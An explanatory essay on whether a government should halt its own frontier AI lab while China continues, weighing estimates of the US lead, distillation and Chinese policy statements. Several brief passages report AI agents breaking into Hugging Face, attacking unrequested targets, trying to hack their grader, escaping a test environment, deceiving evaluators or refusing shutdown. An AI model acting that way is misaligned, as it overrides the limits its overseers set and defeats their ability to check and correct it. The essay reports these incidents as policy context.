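# Halting a Domestic AI Project While a Rival State Continues: The Relative-Gains Argument

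## The argument and the four premises it rests on

The relative-gains argument is an objection to stopping a dangerous technology project at home while a rival state pursues the same technology. In the case of AI, a government has a frontier lab on its soil, meaning a developer of some of the world's most capable AI models. Officials believe the lab's next system may be dangerous and can order the lab to stop, but the order would not bind labs in a rival state that are working on similar systems. Proponents of the argument conclude that the government should let its own lab continue, because falling behind the rival would be worse than the danger that stopping would avoid. Nearly all of the debate concerns the United States and China, since American labs build the leading models and Chinese labs are their closest competitors.

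The danger is misalignment risk, the chance that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and escapes their control, in the extreme case with catastrophic results. A rough military parallel is a homing torpedo that locks onto the submarine that fired it. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the frontier lab Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. He conceded that the damage was minimal, but he worried that a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could do catastrophic damage.

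A halt is a government order, or a lab's own decision, that stops development of more capable models for a period. Aviation regulators similarly grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in 2019 until the company had fixed its flight-control software, while Airbus went on selling aircraft. A state can stop a lab by law, by refusing a licence, or by cutting off the advanced chips and electricity that frontier training needs. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* sets out a scheme in which governments would enforce a ban on domestic companies by monitoring high-performance chips.

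American officials showed in June 2026 how fast they can act. The Commerce Department used national security export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, and that the company could comply only by switching both models off for every customer. The department lifted the controls eighteen days later, on 30 June, according to a company notice that Willison (2026) reposted.

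That order concerned access to finished models and left Anthropic free to train new ones. The legal basis for halting training is less clear. President Trump's executive order of the same month contains a clause stating that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing of AI development. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls this clause the most important in the order. The Center for American Progress nonetheless sees "de facto licensing" in the administration's actions since then. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that a bipartisan bill would go further and let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems capable of "catastrophic harm".

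### The four premises

Politicians and executives tend to make the argument in a sentence. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, Amodei recalled an objection to American AI safety bills, that "if we slow ourselves down, China will just jump ahead and beat us", and called it "absolutely correct".

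Both remarks are about the lead, which is the time, in months, that the second-placed country needs to match the first country's best current models. If one navy launches a new class of submarine in January and its rival can launch an equal in July, the first has a lead of six months. Stated in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. The rival continues. If the government halts its own labs, the rival state's labs go on developing more capable models.
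2. The rival then takes the lead. Its models overtake the best ones that the halted labs have.
3. The lead turns into power. The rival can use its better AI to gain military, economic or political power over the state that stopped.
4. That loss is worse than the misalignment risk that the halt removes.

From these it follows that the government should not halt its lab. Without any one of them it does not follow.

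If the rival stops as well, neither state overtakes the other, and both merely delay the benefits. Most campaigners for a pause want this kind of joint halt. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* quotes the activist group PauseAI, which asks for a treaty that China would also have to sign, and complains that opponents keep attacking a unilateral pause that "almost nobody" wants. The complaint describes the campaigners fairly, but it does not help officials who face a dangerous training run next month and have no treaty. Senior Chinese advisers have so far rejected a slowdown, according to the Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

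A rival that continues may also fail to overtake. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that the United States could slow down and probably stay ahead, because Chinese labs get much of their progress from American work. This contradicts the usual expectation that China would keep its present pace and eventually pass the United States. The article's finding is about slowing, and a lead would be harder to keep through a long halt. But if a halt only narrows the lead, the state that stopped still has the better models, and the rest of the argument doesn't apply.

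The argument also depends on better AI models giving a state more power. If a lead brought only prestige and sales, few officials would accept a risk of catastrophe to keep it. ChinaTalk's *AI Race* makes an economic case for this premise. If China were first to build AI that transforms an economy, the gap in output between it and the United States could widen exponentially, and an economic and technological edge has often decided wars. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China carries on, but he finds the link between better models and power "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a marginal advantage on a frontier model becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. The legal scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, deny that there is a race worth running.

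Someone can accept all of this and still favour a halt if they think life under a stronger China would be bad but losing control of AI would be worse. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) describes the decision as one between the risk of losing control of AI and the risk of losing a lead in it. Anthropic's scenarios for 2028 start from the position that democracies "must lead" in developing and deploying AI. That position is a judgement about how bad losing that lead would be, made by a company whose AI development a halt would stop.

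The comparison is with only the part of the misalignment risk that the halt removes, because labs in the rival state may also lose control of their systems, and the consequences may spread beyond its borders. So the surer officials are that the rival will continue, the more they expect to lose by halting and the less safety they expect to gain. The gain also depends on how researchers use the time. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He thinks today's models are informative enough that an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk.

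The premises also form a chain, so uncertainty about each one compounds. An official who is 80 percent confident in each of the first three, assuming the earlier ones hold, should be about 51 percent confident that all three are true (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A 51 percent chance of subjection to a rival may still be worse than the misalignment risk, but it is well below the certainty implied by "China will just jump ahead".

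### Relative gains and the security dilemma

The argument takes its name from a distinction in the study of international politics between absolute gains, which are a state's own benefits, and relative gains, which are its benefits compared with a rival's. If a trade agreement brings one country $3 billion a year and its neighbour $5 billion, both should sign if they consider only absolute gains. But the first country would fall $2 billion further behind each year, which matters if the neighbour spends the money on warships.

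A halt looks worse when measured by relative gains than by absolute gains. 80,000 Hours notes that most Chinese AI companies release their best models for anyone to download. An American hospital could therefore use a Chinese model while American labs stood idle, and so long as the releases continued, the country would lose less in absolute terms than it first appears. This would not reassure an official who counts relative gains, because the Chinese army would also have the model, and would have it first, perhaps in a better version.

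A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and prompt it to respond in kind. For example, a government that fears invasion moves artillery to the border, and its neighbour, which cannot tell defensive guns from offensive ones, brings up its own. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the idea its best-known treatment in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). His *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* explains that the problem can persist even when both states have good intentions, because a state that is certain of its rival's peaceful aims today cannot rule out that those aims will change or guarantee its own future conduct.

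AI policy has the same structure. Washington may want a lead for protection, and Beijing may see that lead as a threat. Even proposals for restraint can look hostile from the other side. Qi's (2026) article in China's Global Times, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, cites Chinese experts who interpret Amodei's call for slower progress as a plan to contain China. Lack of information makes this worse. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* asks whether Washington would accept a freeze if it could not confirm that Beijing was honouring it.

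The premise that the rival will continue can be self-fulfilling. If officials in both capitals accept the relative-gains argument, each government continues because it expects the other to, whatever either would have preferred. Evidence that China is racing is therefore weak evidence about what China would do if the United States stopped.

### Stop, halt, slowdown and release delay

People use "pause" for several different policies. *Pause For Thought* describes a debate whose participants all thought AI dangerous but still could not agree on what the word meant. Four measures need to be distinguished, because the argument applies more strongly to some than to others.

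A permanent stop ends frontier development for good, as Germany ended nuclear power when it closed its last reactors in 2023. The argument is strongest against a permanent stop by one country alone, because even a slow rival will eventually catch up unless its progress stalls. Getting little help from the leader's work would only delay the rival. Anyone who defends a unilateral permanent stop therefore has to contest one of the other premises.

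Whether a country keeps its lead through a temporary halt depends on how long the halt lasts. A country with a six-month lead that halts for three months is by definition still ahead when it resumes, although by less. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic delayed pretraining (the long first stage of building a model) for its next flagship by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued in the meantime. Six weeks is short compared with the American lead, which most estimates put at six or seven months, and only one lab was waiting. But a halt for safety may have no natural end date. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, and a government that halts its labs "until the systems are safe" could lose its lead before that condition is met.

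A slowdown reduces the rate of capability progress without stopping it. In 2026 its supporters began to call it pacing. Parrack defines pacing as deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed, for instance by capping the computing power labs use for it, while they continue to deploy AI. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a much more capable model to help build its successor.

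Under a slowdown, the lead shrinks gradually. If the leading country moves at a fraction *s* of its former speed and the rival keeps up the leader's old pace, a lead of *L* months lasts *L* / (1 − *s*) months. A six-month lead therefore lasts a year at half speed and two years at three-quarters speed. The lead lasts longer if the rival depends on the leader's advances, because the rival then slows down too. These figures do not account for a rival that speeds up.

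Much of the confusion in public debate comes from treating a slowdown as a halt. Amodei wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Days later Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that a moratorium on AI development would lose the competitive edge to China, an objection to a measure Amodei had not proposed. Amodei agrees with Johnson about moratoriums. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, and in the same paragraph he asks for a slowdown. Rejecting a halt while supporting a slowdown is consistent if a slowdown leaves the United States in front and a halt does not.

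The mildest measure is to delay the release of finished models while labs keep building new ones. The relative-gains argument hardly applies here, because the home country's best model still exists and its government can use it. A delay may even slow the rival, since Chinese labs learn from American models once they can query them. But this measure also does the least to address misalignment. A later release date would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they got out of a test environment.

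Officials have cited competition with China even against giving the government early access to new models. The signed version of the June executive order gave the government access 30 days in advance, down from 90 in an early draft. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes the cut as a likely compromise, due partly to people in the administration who feared that regulation would harm innovation and threaten the American edge over China.

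## Whether China would carry on if the United States stopped

The Chinese government's public statements about slowing AI leave open what it would do if the United States halted its labs. It came closest to an answer at a routine briefing on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing. A Reuters reporter noted that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all called for slower frontier development, and that Amodei thought a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American national security. The foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, gave a three-sentence reply, published in the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026). He said that AI mattered to the wellbeing of all humanity, that all parties should promote its "open and inclusive development", and that "fear-mongering, confrontation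 and vicious competition" would only hinder global governance.

Much of the press took this as a refusal. The Russian business daily Ведомости (2026) said in its headline, *Китай отверг призывы американских разработчиков замедлить развитие ИИ*, that China had rejected the calls. On a Russian technology site, Darth Sahara (2026) wrote in *Правительство Китая отвергло призывы миллиардеров из технологической отрасли к замедлению развития ИИ* that Beijing saw no reason for a pause. Guo did not say either of these things. His words in Chinese can also be read more narrowly. In *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益*, a dispatch for the state news agency Xinhua, 吴 and 曹 (2026) quote him as objecting to the spreading of "threat narratives", a phrase that fits Amodei's claim about China at least as well as his warnings about AI.

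Bloomberg asked the ministry to clarify. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026* (2026) reproduces the written answer, in which Guo said that China put equal emphasis on development and security, and that the speed of AI made it more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) quotes the end of the answer, where Guo said that no single country or company could find effective solutions and that the United Nations should play the main role.

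So the government accepts that AI could escape control, wants a say in the rules, and has already started to build its own forum for making them. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 20, 2026* (2026). But Guo did not offer a slowdown in either reply, and Bloomberg's reporters, cited by Ведомости, saw no sign that Beijing would slow down voluntarily.

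### State media and advisers

State media were much blunter than the ministry. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reports that the Global Times, a tabloid owned by the Communist Party's main newspaper, called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". A Global Times editorial quoted in Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* accused him of trying to shut China out of AI governance and preserve American "monopolistic hegemony". It also warned that excluding China from AI innovation would increase the risk of losing control of AI worldwide, which fits poorly with the idea that Beijing thinks the danger is invented. A Global Times editorial shows what the Party is content to see in print, but it doesn't commit the government to anything.

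The clearest rejection of a slowdown came from advisers. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". He was speaking at a forum at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, which the South China Morning Post covered in early December. According to the Free Press Journal's summary of that report, he argued that regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry. Gong Ke, who heads a state-backed institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces, not powerful figures with vested interests, should set the pace. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation.

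Both men would accept some limits. Gong wants to require companies to report incidents. Gao would restrict systems that could go beyond their design limits or rewrite their own goals, which are close to the systems that worry Amodei. The session's moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, warned that even the developers of the strongest models may fail to foresee which of them will break its limits. If Xue is right, a regulator following Gao's approach will sometimes learn that a system is dangerous only after it has broken its limits.

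These people are influential advisers, but they do not make the decisions. They were also responding to a proposal from American executives whose companies compete with Chinese ones. As far as the reports show, nobody at the forum discussed what China should do if the American government had already closed American labs.

### What Xi has said, and what the rules require

China's leaders use stronger language about losing control than their advisers do. In June 2026 Premier Li Qiang told a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian that the risks of losing control of technology were "increasingly prominent", according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Xi Jinping said China and the United States should coordinate to prevent AI security risks and make sure the technology always stays under human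 control. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, which quotes the remark from Xinhua, also reports that Donald Trump told the same summit he would not permit "globalist" regulation of AI.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework first mentioned loss of control in September 2024, well before the American incidents of 2026. A national standards committee writes the framework, a set of guidelines, under the direction of the internet regulator. *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη εκτός ελέγχου*, published by enikos.gr, relays a Reuters report describing the text. The 2024 version did not rule out that an AI could acquire outside resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden, unforeseen leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

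The committee published version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, the day of Guo's first reply. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean analysis, finds that the document treats AI agents as a separate category of risk and discusses real cases of models that deceived their evaluators or refused to shut down. Under the recommended controls, each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a human approves any high-risk action, and the operator withdraws an agent's credentials when retiring it.

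Version 3.0 is evidence of concern, but weak evidence that China would stop. Its controls govern how companies test and deploy systems, and none that officials and reporters describe limits how capable a model may become. The testing also has gaps. According to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at the internet regulator's data centre, told state television that China urgently needed regular professional tests for poisoned training data, back doors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. China has no comprehensive AI law yet, although the government said in May that it was speeding up work on one.

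The framework also defines safety more broadly than most American proposals do. OhmyNews points to a clause that lists supply-chain cuts caused by other countries' export controls as an inherent safety risk of AI. By that definition, the tighter chip controls that Amodei wants alongside slower progress would make AI less safe.

### Superintelligence or wide adoption

How hard China would work on AI during an American halt depends partly on what it wants from the technology. One view is that Beijing is racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. The other is that it mainly wants to put ordinary AI into as many factories, hospitals and offices as possible.

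Official policy supports the second view. The "AI Plus" initiative aims to put AI to use across the economy, and Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* places it at the centre of China's plans for 2026 to 2030. When the State Council, China's cabinet, set out the initiative in August 2025, its headline targets were for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. In CDRF's briefing on the China Development Forum, one speaker, Zhu Qiuguo, describes the priority as getting AI out of the laboratory and into the real economy.

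Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, argues, in Darth Sahara's summary, that Americans see a winner-take-all contest, while Beijing assumes that even if the United States arrives first, Chinese industry will soon catch up, as it did with smartphones and electric cars. Yang Qiang, a professor in Hong Kong, made the same point in January, using the example of the internet, which began in America before Chinese companies turned it into products such as WeChat. Usage figures fit this account. According to OhmyNews' *'AI 위협론', 미국과 중국의 입장은 어떻게 다른가*, Chinese models handled about 57 trillion of the 115 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) that went through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models, in the first week of September, and had led American models there for nineteen weeks.

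The best evidence for a race comes from Chinese companies. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told its cloud conference in September 2025 that artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most intellectual work, was only a beginning and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. In January 2026 the heads of AI work at Tencent, Alibaba's Qwen team, Zhipu and Kimi attended a summit called AGI-Next, according to The Standard's *AI trend shifts from simple chat to intelligent agents*. Some talked openly about overtaking the Americans. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, thought a Chinese company could lead the world in AI within three to five years. Lin Junyang, then the technical head of Qwen, put the chance of a Chinese company surpassing OpenAI or Google DeepMind in that time below 20 percent.

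Lin's reason, as Inc. Russia relays it, was that American companies had ten to a hundred times as much computing power and could spend a great deal of it on the next generation of research, while Chinese labs used most of theirs to meet daily demand. China's emphasis on applications may therefore reflect what Beijing wants or only what its chips allow. The government's drive for self-reliance in chips is consistent with either explanation, because a country needs chips both to serve customers and to train frontier models.

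On balance, the evidence suggests that the Chinese state puts adoption first and that the labs want to do more than the state has so far asked of them. The state's priorities could change, because officials who see a rival's model as a weapon are less likely to accept being behind. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously threaten China's critical information infrastructure, according to Reuters.

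Under either view, China would probably keep developing better models while American labs paused, since a country that wants AI in every factory also wants that AI to improve. The two views differ on how fast China would go and what it would take to persuade it to join the halt. If Beijing expects to catch up anyway and cares mostly about applications, it loses little by agreeing to limits on the most capable models.

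### Three ways to read an American halt

China's response would also depend on whether its leaders saw an American halt as a trap, a chance to overtake the United States, or evidence that the danger is real.

If Chinese officials saw the American halt as a trap, they would suspect American labs of continuing in secret or planning to resume once China had committed to stopping. Chinese labs would continue at least as fast as before, and Chinese diplomats would attach conditions to any restraint, most obviously an end to the chip controls.

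Public statements fit this prediction best. According to Ведомости, Bloomberg reported that Beijing feared the United States would use AI safety to justify new restrictions on Chinese developers. The fear had some basis. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation, or training their models on the outputs of stronger American ones, on an "industrial scale". The next day China's commerce ministry called the charge baseless and threatened countermeasures, but also offered talks. Three days later Amodei asked for a slowdown, a crackdown on distillation and tighter chip controls in a single essay. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University accepts that security and intellectual property can be legitimate grounds for such measures. But he told the Singapore newspaper 联合早报, in *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义*, that they become competition policy if the final test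 is whether they delay China's progress.

All of this concerns a slowdown that Amodei designed to preserve the American lead. A halt that used up the lead would be harder to dismiss as a trick, because it would hurt the United States. There has been one small test of whether such sacrifices impress Chinese observers. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted in Qi's September article that no company would really slow down. By December, Anthropic had delayed its next flagship, and Altman had said that slower development had done real harm to OpenAI's competitive position. Gao and Gong still rejected the idea. But a few slower months at two companies are much less than a national halt, and outsiders could verify very little of the slowdown.

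A Chinese government that saw a chance to overtake the United States would speed up. It might move computing power from customers to training, put new state money into the leading labs and try to hire idle American researchers. No Chinese official has publicly described a halt in these terms, but an official who held this view would have good reason to keep quiet about it. The lab leaders' remarks from January are more useful evidence. Lin was pessimistic because OpenAI and others were putting enormous resources into next-generation research, which a halt would stop. Someone who gave China a one-in-five chance with American labs running should give it a better chance if they closed, though how much better depends on China's own chips. But a leadership that thinks as Chan describes would feel less need to hurry.

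Finally, China might take the halt as a warning. The United States has strong commercial and military reasons to continue, so Chinese officials could infer from a halt that the Americans may have seen alarming behaviour in their AI systems. China would then want to see the evidence, check its own labs' systems for the same behaviour, and restrict at least the kinds of work that had alarmed the Americans.

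Chinese readers are already somewhat prepared for this. 中評社's *AI接連“越界” 失控風險引發科技業警覺*, a Hong Kong agency report that draws on Chinese state television, said in September that a series of break-ins at real organisations by American models had made the risk of losing control more concrete. In August, researchers found that a Chinese model, Kimi K3 from the Beijing company Moonshot, had got around the test environment of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to the Reuters report. Gao already accepts limits on systems that rewrite their own goals.

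The incidents were public knowledge when Gao and Gong spoke, and neither thought they justified a slower pace, which counts against this reading. Yet Gong's complaint was about vested interests and a lack of evidence. The American government would answer that complaint much better than an executive's essay could if it stopped its own labs and handed over the test results. If it stopped them but kept the results secret, Beijing would have to decide whether the halt was a trap or an opportunity.

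China would therefore very probably carry on through a short halt that Washington didn't explain, because it would have no reason to stop. This is much less certain for a long halt supported by published evidence, though even then a complete Chinese stop seems unlikely. It is easier to imagine Chinese labs continuing to improve ordinary models but holding back from systems that build or modify their own successors. The first premise would still be true, since China's models would keep getting better. But the halt would have improved safety more than its opponents expect, because the most dangerous work would have slowed in both countries.

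### The same argument from the other side

Chinese commentators also make the relative-gains argument. Ma told Qi that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". On his account, slowing down would help China's rival stay ahead. Mike Johnson makes the same argument about a moratorium in the United States. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, said in the same article that Americans always assume others will do to them what they would do to others.

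People who warn about AI also meet with suspicion in both countries, and anyone who asks for restraint can expect to hear that the other side benefits. Mint reports that in September Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" and said that critics were playing into the hands of people who might include China. Meanwhile, the Global Times told its readers that the same warnings were a plan to hold China back.

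Each side also describes itself as the responsible one. In 环球时报's *涉AI，特朗普最新表态* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University says that many American companies think the winner takes all, while China has built a fairly complete system of regulation. American officials say that the United States must lead because China would misuse a lead. Each side can point out that the other's labs keep releasing stronger models and that its prominent figures refuse to slow down. Analysts in Beijing can quote Johnson as easily as analysts in Washington can quote Gao. If statements like these prove that China is racing, they also prove that the United States is, so neither side can claim that only the other is racing.

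This also limits what Chinese refusals can show about a halt. China made all of them while American labs were ahead and still working. It was refusing to slow down while the United States kept its lead, and most American officials would also refuse if the positions were reversed. China has the stronger reason to refuse, since a country that slows down while it is behind accepts second place. Its refusal was therefore predictable under any of the three readings, and a government that would exploit an American halt would have said much the same in September as one that would join it.

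## Whether China would overtake, and how soon

Whether China would take the lead during a temporary American halt depends on how long the halt lasts, how far behind Chinese models are when it begins, and how fast Chinese labs would progress without newer American models to learn from. Most estimates from 2026 put Chinese models four to nine months behind. The labs' rate of progress without newer American models is much less certain.

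### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four or more than 14, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI combines each model's results on many tests into a single score. DeepSeek-V3.2, for instance, scored 144.6 in December 2025, and its lag is the time that had passed since an American model first scored that high. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out ten days after DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 152.0.

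The backward-looking gap, as the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 calls it in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, is the time since the leader first had a model as good as the laggard's best model today. The forward-looking gap is the time the laggard will need to match the leader's best model today. Officials considering a halt care about the forward-looking gap, but published figures nearly always report the backward-looking one because the forward-looking gap has to be forecast. The two are equal only while both countries progress at a steady speed, which a halt would end.

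A ranking on a single date can also mislead, because new models are released intermittently. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell because American companies had released new models.

Government evaluators found similar lags in 2026. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To the US Faster Than Before* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute focuses on abilities that matter for security, such as hacking, so the narrowing may not hold for AI in general. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in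 *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, cite a May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation in support of a lag of around eight months.

Reports that the gap has almost vanished usually express it in points rather than months. The Next Web (2026) gave the gap as 2.7 percent, a figure from Stanford University's AI Index. In March 2026 the leading American model scored 1,503 on Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, and the best Chinese model scored 1,464. The percentage appears to be the 39-point difference divided by 1,464. But Arena scores, like chess ratings, have no meaningful zero, so a percentage difference between them means very little. By the usual chess formula, a 39-point advantage means that users would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. This narrow margin in users' preferences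 is compatible with a lag of half a year on difficult work. Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6 percent for June, reported in The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, also doesn't show how long China would need to close the gap.

Estimates of the American lead in months have a different weakness, because they usually rely on release dates. American companies often hold back their strongest models for months, while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to Epoch's estimate of seven, for a total of nine. The two months are the writer's personal estimate, but adjusting the lead upward seems right. This correction matters for a halt because a government that stops training would still have the unreleased models.

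The American lead seems to have grown in late 2026. At the end of November, the best public American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's index, and China's best, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the lag could reach nine months, although a change in how the firm calculates its index explains part of the difference in scores. Forecasts about Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed Washington in the spring, point to a similar lag. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that a co-founder of the Chinese lab Zhipu promised a model equal to Mythos by the end of 2026, and that the think tank IAPS expected one in February 2027. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, so these forecasts imply a gap of eight to ten months.

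### How much of the lead distillation recovers

The American lead comes largely from chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has estimated how large a lead those chips should produce and how much Chinese labs reduce it through distillation, which means training on the outputs of American models. ChinaTalk set out the calculation in December 2026.

IFP estimates the American lead from computing power. The top American labs have roughly 16 times as much as the top Chinese labs, even counting the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how AI capabilities have risen with computing power in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP then estimates, from the little evidence available, such as DeepSeek's own experiments, that distillation lets Chinese labs recover about 6.5 months. That leaves a lead of about 6.5 months, close to what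 Epoch measures.

In one experiment of this kind, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples that its most powerful model had produced. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

80,000 Hours compares the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The comparison works if every doubling of the computing advantage adds the same amount of time to the lead. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings and gives a 13-month lead, so each doubling adds 3.25 months. The 6.5 months that distillation removes is therefore equivalent to two doublings, or a factor of four. In general, an advantage of *r* times gives a lead of 3.25 × log₂ *r* months before distillation.

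The 13-month figure is based on the assumption that American and Chinese labs differ only in computing power. If Chinese researchers got more out of each chip, their lag without distillation would be shorter, and distillation would explain less. ChinaTalk doubts that they do, citing Anson Ho of Epoch, who sees little reason why labs with few chips should find better methods faster than labs that can run more experiments. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

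The 6.5-month figure is weaker because it depends on results like DeepSeek's carrying over to the frontier. A model already close to the frontier has less to learn from a competitor's model than a small model has to learn from a much larger one made by the same company. The competitor is also trying to prevent that learning.

The figures also don't quite fit together. If the true lead is nine months and distillation recovers 6.5 months, China would be more than 15 months behind without distillation, which is more than the chips explain. American labs may have some other advantage, such as better researchers, or one of the estimates may be too high.

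Other writers convert a chip advantage into lead time differently. In late 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equated a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, whereas IFP's figures would give about 11 months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected a fivefold advantage to leave China only three to six months behind, partly because both countries spread their chips over many companies and uses. IFP's figures would give seven and a half months before accounting for distillation and about four after. These estimates of the US lead from chips range from three months to two years, which is not precise enough to plan a halt around.

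### Why Chinese labs would slow down too

Distillation is one kind of fast-following, in which a trailing lab makes progress with fewer resources by learning from the leader. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider saves energy by staying close behind another. A lab a few months behind can adopt efficiency improvements that the leader has already shown to work. It can buy training data and practice tasks after the price has dropped. It can also read American researchers' published work or steal their unpublished work.

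Much of China's progress depends on American labs continuing to advance. The Hindustan Times article compares China to a water-skier, who may at times go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. American labs now spend more than half their computing power on techniques related to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked. A Chinese lab that trains on the finished model's answers gets much of the resulting skill without spending computing power on the failed attempts. If American labs stopped producing new skills, Chinese labs would have to run those attempts themselves.

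Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, seems to agree. He banned the company's AI division from distilling outside models. One of his reasons, according to Chinese media cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, was that copying Claude could at best help ByteDance keep closing the gap and would hardly let it surpass Claude.

If American labs slow to a fraction *s* of their old speed and China keeps its pace, a lead of *L* months lasts *L* / (1 − *s*) months. But if a share *d* of China's speed comes from following American labs, China slows too, to 1 − *d*(1 − *s*) of its old speed, and the lead lasts *L* / ((1 − *d*)(1 − *s*)) months. With American labs at half speed, a seven-month lead lasts 14 months if none of China's speed comes from following them, about 19 months if a quarter does, and 28 months if half does.

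IFP's estimate that distillation has closed half of the gap describes China's present position, so it can't simply be used as *d*. The share of next year's Chinese progress that will come from American work could be larger or smaller than half.

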